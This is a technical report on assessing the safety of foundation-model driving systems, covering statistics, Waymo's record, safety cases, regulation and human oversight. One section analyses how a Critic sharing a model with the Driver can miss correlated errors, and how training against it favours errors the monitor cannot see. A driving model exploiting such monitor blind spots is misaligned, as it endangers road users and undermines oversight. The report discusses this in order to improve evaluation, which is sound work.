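Here f is the network, X is the set of inputs and S is the set of acceptable outputs. For example, a tiny network might add the outputs of two units, max(0, x − 1) and max(0, 1 − x). If x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 0.1, so the sum cannot exceed 0.2. This proves that the network stays below a limit of 0.3 for all of the infinitely many values of x in that range.

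The same method cannot prove that the network stays below 0.15, even though its true maximum is 0.1, because it ignores that the two units are never active together. A program can prove this bound by treating values of x above and below 1 separately, but n such units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

Reluplex, a verification program from 2017, proved properties of neural networks with 300 hidden units each, built for an aircraft collision avoidance system. Newer programs can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they usually prove only that tiny changes to one particular image cannot change its label. Randomised smoothing instead classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, which gives a statistical guarantee that small changes will not alter the result. Classifying 10,000 copies at 99 milliseconds each would take more than 16 minutes per decision.

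### Why proofs about parts do not cover a whole VLA

An engineer could cap the braking and curvature that a VLA's decoder outputs and prove that every trajectory stays within those limits. The car could still drive smoothly into a road that a worker has closed with a stop paddle. To rule that out, the engineer would need a mathematical definition of all images that show such a worker, and none exists.

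A proof about the action expert assumes something about the numbers it receives from the VLM, so somebody must also prove that the VLM always supplies such numbers. The reasoning trace makes this harder, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰⁰ possible traces of 40 tokens. The car's movement also changes what the cameras see, so a complete proof would have to cover the street and everyone on it. For now, proofs are more useful for small components, such as a checker that enforces a following distance.

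### How many miles without a death?

The statistical alternative is to drive and count, using the same arithmetic that gave 300 million miles for a rate of one death per 100 million. If nobody dies during the test, 95% confidence requires

miles = 3.0 / target rate

For a target of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the recent US rate, this gives about 275 million miles. Any death during the test raises the required mileage. The last column of the table is based on 4 million miles a week, slightly less than Waymo's fleet now drives.

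| Deaths during the test | Miles needed | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 69 weeks |
| 1 | 435 million | 109 weeks |
| 2 | 578 million | 144 weeks |
| 3 | 711 million | 178 weeks |

A car whose true death rate is half the target would still have a 78% chance of failing this test, because at least one death would be that likely in 275 million miles. The company also has to set the distance in advance, because driving until the results look good would make the stated confidence too high.

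### Waymo's record

Waymo's *From the road* (2026) covers more than 220 million driverless miles in five areas through March 2026. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the differences in crash counts behind Waymo's percentages. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Crashes | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
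|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 94% | 45 | about 48 | about 3 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 306 | about 373 | about 67 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 707 | about 862 | about 155 |

The 94% reduction in serious crashes is based on only about three crashes. Given chance variation in that count, the reduction could be anywhere from 82% to 99%, treating the human figure as exact. This is still strong evidence of fewer serious crashes, but it does not establish a lower death rate. At the US rate, about 2.4 deaths would be expected over this distance, so even a record with no deaths would not show a lower rate with 95% confidence.

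Waymo compares the crash rate of its driverless cars with that of human drivers on surface streets. It uses the same areas and period for both and counts crashes regardless of fault, which avoids disputes about blame. Waymo updates the data in line with NHTSA's crash reporting, so outsiders can check many of the crashes against federal records. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) left Atlanta and Mountain View out of the comparison because its cars had driven too few miles there. It fairly excluded both the miles and the crashes from those cities. Waymo later added Atlanta.

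An earlier study, accepted by a peer-reviewed journal, covered 56.7 million miles and broke down crashes by type. Waymo reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 96% fewer at junctions. These results make it less likely that Waymo's vehicles perform poorly around pedestrians despite the overall improvement.

The comparison has limits, though. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads, so the results are weak evidence about rural roads or unmapped towns. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Finally, Waymo achieved this record with its complete service, including its lidar, maps, validation layer and support staff, so a company that builds a camera-only VLA cannot use the record as evidence for its own car.

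### Why a retrained model cannot inherit the record

Even Waymo cannot assume that its record will hold for its next model, because retraining can change a network's behaviour in situations where nobody meant to change it. The new version might handle burning vehicles better but stop recognising a particular type of paddle. The intended improvement can also fail, as it did with the school buses in Austin.

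By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had about 48 serious crashes in 220 million miles. To show a lower rate than theirs, a new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash, which would take Waymo's fleet less than four weeks. To show that it was no worse than the old version, which had about three serious crashes in 220 million miles, it would have to drive another 220 million without one. That would take about 55 weeks, and Waymo would probably have replaced the new version by then.

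The company would also collect those miles only after the new version had reached public roads. Before that, it has to rely on comparisons between the old and new versions. It can run both through the same recorded situations and scenarios and have engineers examine every case in which they behave differently. If the sensors, maps and validation layer haven't changed, evidence about them remains useful. The company can release the new version to a few cars at first, which limits the harm from a mistake but also slows the collection of miles.

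### How a safety case combines the evidence

A safety case breaks the claim that a car is acceptably safe into smaller claims and connects each of them to evidence. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* contrasts this approach with a single performance figure that every vehicle must reach. For road closures, part of a safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine the claim |
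|---|---|---|
| The developer knows what closures the car will meet | Fleet recordings and roadworks permits | New recordings show closures that fit none of the known types |
| The car recognises the worker and reads the paddle | Tests on real images, with separate results for rain, darkness and glare | The test set contains only a few different workers |
| The car responds correctly | Thousands of simulated variants | Simulated workers always stand in the middle of the lane |
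| The simulation is accurate enough | The same closures rebuilt on a test track | The car brakes later on the track than in simulation |
| The car stops safely if the model misses the paddle | Tests with paddle recognition switched off | The checker depends on the same recognition software |

Road data shows which situations matter and how often they occur, simulation covers many variants of them, and track tests show whether the simulation can be trusted. For example, 1,000 simulated runs without a failure put the failure probability below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only in the simulator. If the car then failed twice in 50 comparable runs on a track, more simulation could not establish the same limit for the real car, and the engineers would have to find out why the results differed.

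A safety case can also become a collection of favourable results. A British inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which killed 14 people, criticised the aircraft's safety case because the people preparing it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe. Reviewers of a driving system should therefore be free to look for evidence against each claim and to delay the release if they find it.

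### When the driver, simulator and critic share a model

Waymo's safety process has an additional difficulty, because the Driver, Simulator and Critic all derive from one foundation model. The share of situations in which an error goes unnoticed is

P(unnoticed error) = P(Driver errs) × P(Critic misses it, given that the Driver erred)

Suppose the Driver makes an error in one of every 1,000 difficult situations and the Critic misses 10% of errors in general. If their failures were independent, one error would go unnoticed in every 10,000 situations. If the shared model made the Critic miss 60% of the Driver's errors, six would go unnoticed. Testing the Critic on human drivers' errors could suggest the lower figure even if the higher one were true.

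Training can make the problem worse because Waymo uses the Simulator and Critic to train the Driver through reinforcement learning. This training reduces errors that the Simulator produces and the Critic penalises, but does not target others. The remaining errors will therefore tend to be the ones the Critic is worst at detecting. Adding to the tens of billions of simulated miles that Waymo already evaluates does not solve this.

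There is still a good case for the shared design. A critic has to understand traffic to judge driving, and an independent critic that missed 70% of the Driver's errors would be worse than a related one that missed 60%. The Critic can also see what happened after each decision and doesn't have to answer in a fraction of a second. Waymo argues that the model's explicit representation of objects and lanes provides feedback that software can verify and makes simulation efficient and physically correct. Separate models would not necessarily be independent, since they could be trained on similar recordings that lack examples of stop paddles.

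Waymo also uses feedback from riders and communities, which can reveal errors that all three systems miss. But neither of its posts gives the share of the Driver's errors that the Critic overlooks. Waymo or an outside assessor could measure the overlap in several ways:

- Engineers could deliberately train a Driver to ignore stop paddles and see whether the Critic flags the result.
- People could review a random sample of drives without seeing the Critic's judgement. If people found 50 errors, the Critic found 80 and 40 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 50 × 80 / 40 = 100, so both would have missed about 10. The true number would be higher if people and the Critic tended to overlook the same errors.
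- A critic built on another company's model could grade the final version, provided that nobody had used it to train the Driver.
- Engineers could compare new road incidents with earlier simulations to see which kinds the Simulator had never produced.

The deliberately flawed Driver would be the easiest place to start, because the engineers would know exactly which errors the Critic should find.

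### What the safety standards ask for

Safety standards address much of this evidence. ISO 21448 covers systems that behave dangerously even though nothing has broken, such as a camera system that works as designed but misses a worker in glare. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger such behaviour, reduce the known risks and search for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI components in road vehicles, requires safety requirements specific to the AI, suitable training and test data, an argument that the component meets its requirements, and monitoring after release.

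UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle and its operation, with independent assessment and measurements that show when an assumption no longer holds. None of the three standards sets a crash rate or number of test miles sufficient for every car, so the developer must justify its own targets.

### The UN regulation

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved its first global rules for fully automated driving. Under these rules, as summarized in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, show that its test tools are credible, record safety data in each vehicle and monitor the vehicles after release. The driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

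According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits foundation models, because a developer could train a model to pass a short, fixed set of tests. The result then also depends heavily on whether the authority has the expertise to challenge the manufacturer's argument.

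The rules take two legal forms: a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 agreement, and a Global Technical Regulation that countries in a 1998 agreement write into their own law. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft UN Regulation and gave them six months to object. It will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force sooner, in about a month.

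The guidance on how manufacturers and authorities should interpret the rules is still a draft and due for restructuring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). A separate UN group on AI in vehicles does not plan to submit its reference document until June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* sensibly calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

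### The United States, EU, UK and China

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and no federal authority approves a driving system before release. According to an Office of Management and Budget entry, there is a "patchwork" of state laws and no uniform way to assess automated driving. NHTSA plans to define driving skills that vehicles must demonstrate in repeatable tests. It scheduled the first step, a request for comments, for October 2026, so binding tests are probably far off.

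The US also belongs to the 1998 agreement. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin adopting all or part of the UN rules but can decline if it gives a reason.

Other US changes mainly remove obstacles. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the Department of Transportation has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) describes an October proposal to ease lighting rules and a December workshop on exemptions and guidance. NHTSA also wants to extend crash reporting for automated and Level 2 systems, with modifications, according to its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). These reports matter for safety cases because comparisons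 like Waymo's depend on them.

In the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. Regulation 2018/858, the main type-approval law, incorporates UN regulations as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules (European Commission, 2025). The EU has also had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022.

The EU AI Act applies to cars mainly through this type-approval law. Annex I, Section B, of the Act lists the vehicle laws, and Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in the products they cover from most of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes further vehicle rules. A carmaker therefore does not need a separate AI Act assessment of its driving model, though the supplier of any general-purpose model it is built on may have its own duties.

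**United Kingdom.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an authorisation scheme in which a named company is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027 and to make permits for passenger services available earlier.

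Selected companies can already operate automated vehicles in China under official pilot programmes. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working group that the country's regulation builds on the UN draft but adds more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A manufacturer may therefore be able to reuse much of the safety case it prepares for the UN regulation, but will probably need additional evidence for China.

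## What people in the loop can and cannot do

Many arguments for the safety of driving systems depend on a person correcting the software's mistakes. Engineers reviewing test scenarios can take as long as they need, but a person correcting a moving car has limited time, and their role determines what they can do.

| | Supervising driver | Remote assistant | Passenger giving instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
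| What they see | The road and the car's movement | Camera video, the car's model of its surroundings and a question | The road and whatever the car displays |
| How long they have | Often a second or two | Seconds or minutes, if the car can wait safely | Until shortly before the manoeuvre |
| What they can change | Steering, braking and speed | The answer to a question, a suggested path or the planner's limits | The choice between safe manoeuvres |
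| What happens if they do nothing | The car carries out its plan, even a wrong one | The car resolves the question itself, waits or pulls over | The car follows its route |

### The supervising driver

The driver of a Level 2 car can brake or steer at any moment but usually can't see the trajectory the planner has chosen. The driver also has to notice the software's mistakes without help. If the software misreads a stop paddle, for example, it can't warn the driver about the error.

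Most experiments on takeover times use an alarm. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in a 2019 meta-analysis and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 38 metres. Without an emergency, people take longer. In a 2017 motorway simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 people took back control in a median of about 4.6 seconds when they had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. Individual times ranged from 2 to 26 seconds. Drivers who respond faster don't necessarily respond better. In a 2013 simulator study by Gold and colleagues, drivers with five seconds' warning reacted sooner than those with seven but handled the situation worse.

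These experiments also can't show how often drivers stop paying attention over months of uneventful trips. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT lent cars to 20 drivers for a month. By the end, those driving a Volvo that kept itself in its lane were more than twice as likely as at the beginning to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

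Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to prevent a crash. In a 2018 test-track study by Trent Victor and colleagues, 76 people supervised a car that drove very reliably until it met an obstacle it did not avoid. Despite reminders and explicit instructions about the system's limits, 28% of them hit the obstacle while looking at it. Many had evidently expected the car to react. A camera that monitors the driver's eyes can't detect this kind of misplaced trust, although it can detect phone use.

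In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the operator was looking at a phone and looked up only about a second before the crash. The car's software predated today's foundation models, but a person supervising a vision-language-action model (VLA) could fail in the same way.

Better software can make supervision harder because the driver has to stay alert for longer between mistakes. If a model makes one serious mistake every 1,000 miles, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year has to catch one a month. At one mistake every 12,000 miles, the same driver has to catch one a year, after about 400 uneventful hours at 30 mph.

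### Remote advice and remote driving

A remote assistant only gives advice, while a remote driver steers and brakes the car over a network connection. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies which of these they use.

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its assistants can only give information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure. The lorry acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

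Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. According to Tesla's reply, an assistant can take control only at 2 mph or less and can then drive at up to 10 mph, for example to move the car out of a dangerous position. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay, so the speed limit makes the delay much less dangerous.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It does have a tool that comes close, which lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo said in its reply that nobody had used the tool outside training.

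*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the companies' network delays. The typical one-way delay ranges from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. May Mobility's worst case is 500 milliseconds. Waymo's median is 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for the Philippines, where about half of its assistants work. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

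Waymo says that a remote assistant takes "a matter of seconds" on average to read a question and answer it. Another tenth of a second therefore makes little difference to remote advice, though the Senator's office treats Waymo's longer delay as a safety risk. Familiarity with American roads may matter more. Waymo trains its assistants in the Philippines on American road rules but requires only a Philippine driving licence.

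### How often do the cars need help?

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their assistants intervene. Waymo said that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, and that the cars resolve most requests for help before an assistant answers.

Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 working hours a week, or up to 1.8 minutes of human attention for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips. That is enough time for several short questions per trip, so the seemingly low staffing figure doesn't prove that requests are rare.

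Cruise, the robotaxi company whose car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, reportedly needed human intervention every 2.5 miles. If Waymo's cars asked for help that often over their 4 million weekly miles, its assistants could still spend about 26 seconds on each of the 1.6 million requests. Waymo says a typical interaction lasts only seconds. Its cars may request help far less often than Cruise's did, but we can't infer that from the number of assistants.

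### A car that waits for an answer

*Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (Le Large, Brecht and colleagues, 2025) simulates a remote assistant helping a waiting car whose software has mistaken a smoking manhole cover for an obstacle that blocks the road.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 s | The car stops in front of the manhole cover |
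| 31 s | After 25 seconds at a standstill, the car requests help |
| 57 s | The assistant moves the limit on how far the car may drive |
| 61 s | The assistant approves the trajectory that the planner has calculated with the new limit |
| 78 s | The car has passed the cover, and the assistant returns control to the software |

The assistant took 30 seconds to approve the request. The planner kept the car still during that time, so the car would have stayed where it was if no answer had come. The assistant also watched the manoeuvre and could have stopped it. In another simulated case, a concrete barrier blocked the road, and the assistant extended the area where the planner was allowed to drive.

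This arrangement uses human judgement well because the person decides whether the road is passable and the software works out the movement. But the demonstration covered only two simulated situations and did not measure how often assistants make mistakes. Stopping for 55 seconds in front of a fire engine would also be a serious problem.

### LAVQA: answers that expire

A remote assistant's answer, like a slow VLM's advice, can be out of date by the time it reaches the car. *LAVQA* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for questions where this delay matters, such as "Is the current left-turn gap sufficient to cross?" The assistant chooses from a few answers, such as "go" and "wait".

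LAVQA adds a coloured map of collision risk to the assistant's view from above. Software predicts where other vehicles could be once the answer takes effect, after a delay τ. It then calculates the probability that the car, having taken action a, would not overlap with any of them:

S(a, τ) = P(no overlap at time t + τ)

The action counts as safe if S exceeds 1 − λ. Longer delays make other vehicles' positions less certain, so the area marked as dangerous tends to grow or shift.

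Xie and colleagues tested this in CARLA with 100 runs for each combination of manoeuvre, delay and method. A program simulated the assistant and refused the manoeuvre if the displayed collision probability exceeded 30%. In the comparison runs, it assessed the scene as if its answer would take effect immediately. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision, first without and then with LAVQA.

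| Delay | Merging | Turning right | Turning left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 100% → 16% | 81% → 9% | 49% → 12% |
| 300 ms | 100% → 37% | 83% → 34% | 46% → 16% |
| 400 ms | 100% → 66% | 97% → 73% | 54% → 37% |

The paper's table gives the left-turn figures without LAVQA as 46% at 200 milliseconds and 49% at 300, but its text and calculated ratios fit the reverse order, which this report uses.

Taking the delay into account clearly helped, but two thirds of the merges still ended in a crash at 400 milliseconds, which is far too high a risk. The test delays were also much shorter than a person's response time. Waymo's messages take about 300 milliseconds just to travel to a US centre and back, before anyone has read the question. A real car would have its own collision avoidance, which might prevent many of these crashes. No human assistants took part, and the researchers leave adding a VLM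 to future work.

LAVQA's results are therefore a good reason not to ask a remote assistant about a gap in moving traffic, such as whether the vehicle can turn before another car arrives. The answer can become wrong in half a second, whereas an answer about whether a lane is closed usually stays valid for minutes.

### The wrong answer about a school bus

Remote assistants can give a wrong answer even when the car is stationary and the question is simple. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, which investigates accidents in the US, the car asked a remote assistant "is this a school bus with active signals?" and the assistant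 answered incorrectly.

The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt.

In this case, the car had stopped correctly, and a human assistant's error then led it to commit a violation. Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. The assistant worked in Novi, Michigan, so a long-distance connection to the Philippines was not the cause. The NTSB has not yet explained the error. Waymo evaluates its assistants on both correctness and handling time, which could encourage them to answer quickly, but there is no evidence that this happened here.

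Waymo says that its cars reject unsafe suggestions. Software can check a suggested path for collisions, but it has more difficulty rejecting a false statement about the scene, because the car requests help when its interpretation is uncertain. When the car asks about a school bus, a wrong "no" can endanger a child, whereas a wrong "yes" only causes a short wait. A sensible rule could therefore require a second person to confirm a "no" while the car's cameras still show a stop arm.

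It is not known whether a foundation model was involved. The car ran Waymo's fifth-generation system, and the NTSB does not describe the software that interpreted the bus or generated the question. Waymo has described its current architecture as built on a foundation model, but this car may not have used that architecture.

The assistant's mistake also doesn't explain all of Waymo's trouble with school buses. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the violations occurred after the company said it had finished installing a software fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

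A Waymo car braked but still hit a child who was crossing a street in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that a remote assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. No remote assistant could have prevented the crash in the time available.

### The passenger who gives instructions

A passenger in a driverless car may notice something the software has missed, or may want to turn left. An instruction gives the passenger control only if it changes what the car does. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by starting the same scene twice with different instructions, such as "turn left" and "go straight". Both manoeuvres were safe and possible, so a model that follows instructions should complete each one when instructed.

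This pairing prevents a model from getting credit for what it would do regardless of the instruction. A car that always turns left, whatever the passenger says, would complete half of the individual instructions but none of the pairs. The main test had 64 pairs in CARLA, each in three wordings, and covered turns, speeds, parking spaces and longer tasks. Another 30 pairs used streets reconstructed from real recordings.

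| Model | Instructions completed, CARLA | Pairs completed, CARLA | Instructions completed, reconstructed streets | Pairs completed, reconstructed streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.1% | 1.0% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | Not reported | Not reported | 13.3% | 0% |
| SimLingo | 7.8% | 1.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| LMDrive | 12.2% | 0% | Not reported | Not reported |

In CARLA, 93.2% of successful drives by the six main models had no matching success under the opposite instruction. On the reconstructed streets, Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions and never left the road, but it never succeeded under both instructions in a pair. In one scene, it stayed in its lane whether the passenger asked it to stay or to change lanes, and its general driving score was equally good both times.

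The criteria were strict. To complete a parking instruction, for example, the car had to stand inside the named space at the right angle for long enough. Alpamayo 1.5 completed 31% of the CARLA pairs under looser criteria, so the strict scores understate how much it responds to language. But it still completed none on the reconstructed streets, which should better suit a model trained on real recordings.

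Wording also affected the results, and no model completed both halves of any pair in all three wordings. In 504 attempts, no model completed a task that required it to visit places in order, switch to a fallback under a stated condition or return to an earlier place.

In a separate test on recorded scenes, the instructions changed some models' plans very little. Across 441 pairs of instructions, the reference trajectories for the two instructions were 4 metres apart on average, while the trajectories from each of four models were only 18 to 36 centimetres apart. Spoken instructions are therefore not yet a reliable way for a passenger to correct one of these models. Selecting a destination or pressing a stop button that ordinary software handles would be more dependable.

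### When should the car refuse?

A car should refuse an instruction if there is no safe and legal way to carry it out. If a passenger tells the car to drive past a worker holding up a stop paddle, it should stay where it is and explain why. The car can follow other instructions later or in a modified form. If told to turn left, it can wait for a gap in oncoming traffic. If told to stop on a motorway, it should head for the nearest safe stopping place rather than ignore the request, because the passenger may be ill or may have seen a danger.

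You et al. tested six such conflicts on each of the six main CARLA models. LMDrive avoided the danger in five of its six cases, but only two counted as proper refusals. Across all six models, three responses were fully correct, all of them refusals. All 24 trials that required a fallback or a safer version of the request failed.

The test is small, but it suggests that counting refusals can make a car look safe when it simply ignores every instruction. Developers should therefore give credit for a refusal only if the model also follows a similar instruction when it is safe. A separate checker should make the final decision to refuse, since instructions that can make a VLA perform a manoeuvre could also make it drop its objections.

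### Does a written explanation help people catch errors?

Explanations can improve driving when they give the reason for the car's action. Koo and colleagues tested this in 2015 with 64 people in a simulator, whose car sometimes braked automatically. Drivers who were told only what the car was doing, such as "car is braking", drove poorly. Those who were told only the reason, such as "obstacle ahead", drove better, and people preferred these messages. Drivers who were told both drove most safely but found the messages annoying. All the messages were true, so the experiment did not test whether people would notice a false one.

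Kaufman and colleagues (2025) included false explanations in a simulated driving study with 232 participants. Errors in the explanations lowered people's confidence in the car's driving ability, even when the car drove identically. People therefore noticed at least some of the errors, but a convincing explanation could plausibly make poor driving seem better than it is.

Experiments outside driving give reason to worry about this. Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people answer questions with an AI system's help and found that explanations made them more likely to accept its answers, whether right or wrong. The assistant in Austin made a different mistake by rejecting the question's correct suggestion that the vehicle was a school bus with active signals.

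None of these experiments tested whether drivers could catch the mistakes of a VLA that showed them its reasoning trace. Developers could run such a test in a simulator, with true traces, false traces and no traces, and measure how many errors drivers catch and how often they interrupt a correct manoeuvre.

Reading also takes time. At four words a second, a driver would need about three seconds to read "Stop for the worker holding up a stop paddle in the lane ahead", and a car at 50 km/h would travel more than 40 metres in that time. A short warning sound or a highlighted object would suit the driver better. Written reasons are more useful to a remote assistant helping a stopped car, who has time to compare them with the video before answering.

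### What people can approve, interrupt or only review

A model that makes ten decisions a second makes 27 in the 2.7 seconds a person takes, on average, to take over driving. Even if a person needed only one second to approve each decision, approving an hour of driving would take ten hours. People can approve a goal or a limit that covers many decisions, but not each trajectory of a moving car.

| Decision | What a person can do | Why |
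|---|---|---|
| Which roads and weather the car may drive in | Approve in advance | Company staff have days or weeks |
| Whether to turn left at the next junction | Approve in advance | The passenger can choose well before the turn, if the model follows instructions |
| Whether to pass an obstacle when the car is standing still | Approve in advance | A remote assistant can take half a minute |
| Driving towards a closed lane 100 metres ahead at 50 km/h | Interrupt | An attentive driver has about seven seconds, but a remote assistant may answer too late |
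| Entering a small gap in traffic | Review afterwards, unless a driver is already prepared to brake | The gap can close within a second |
| Braking for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a lorry | Review afterwards | The car has less than a second to start braking |

Because human response is limited in the last two rows, the planner and run-time checks have to be good enough on their own.
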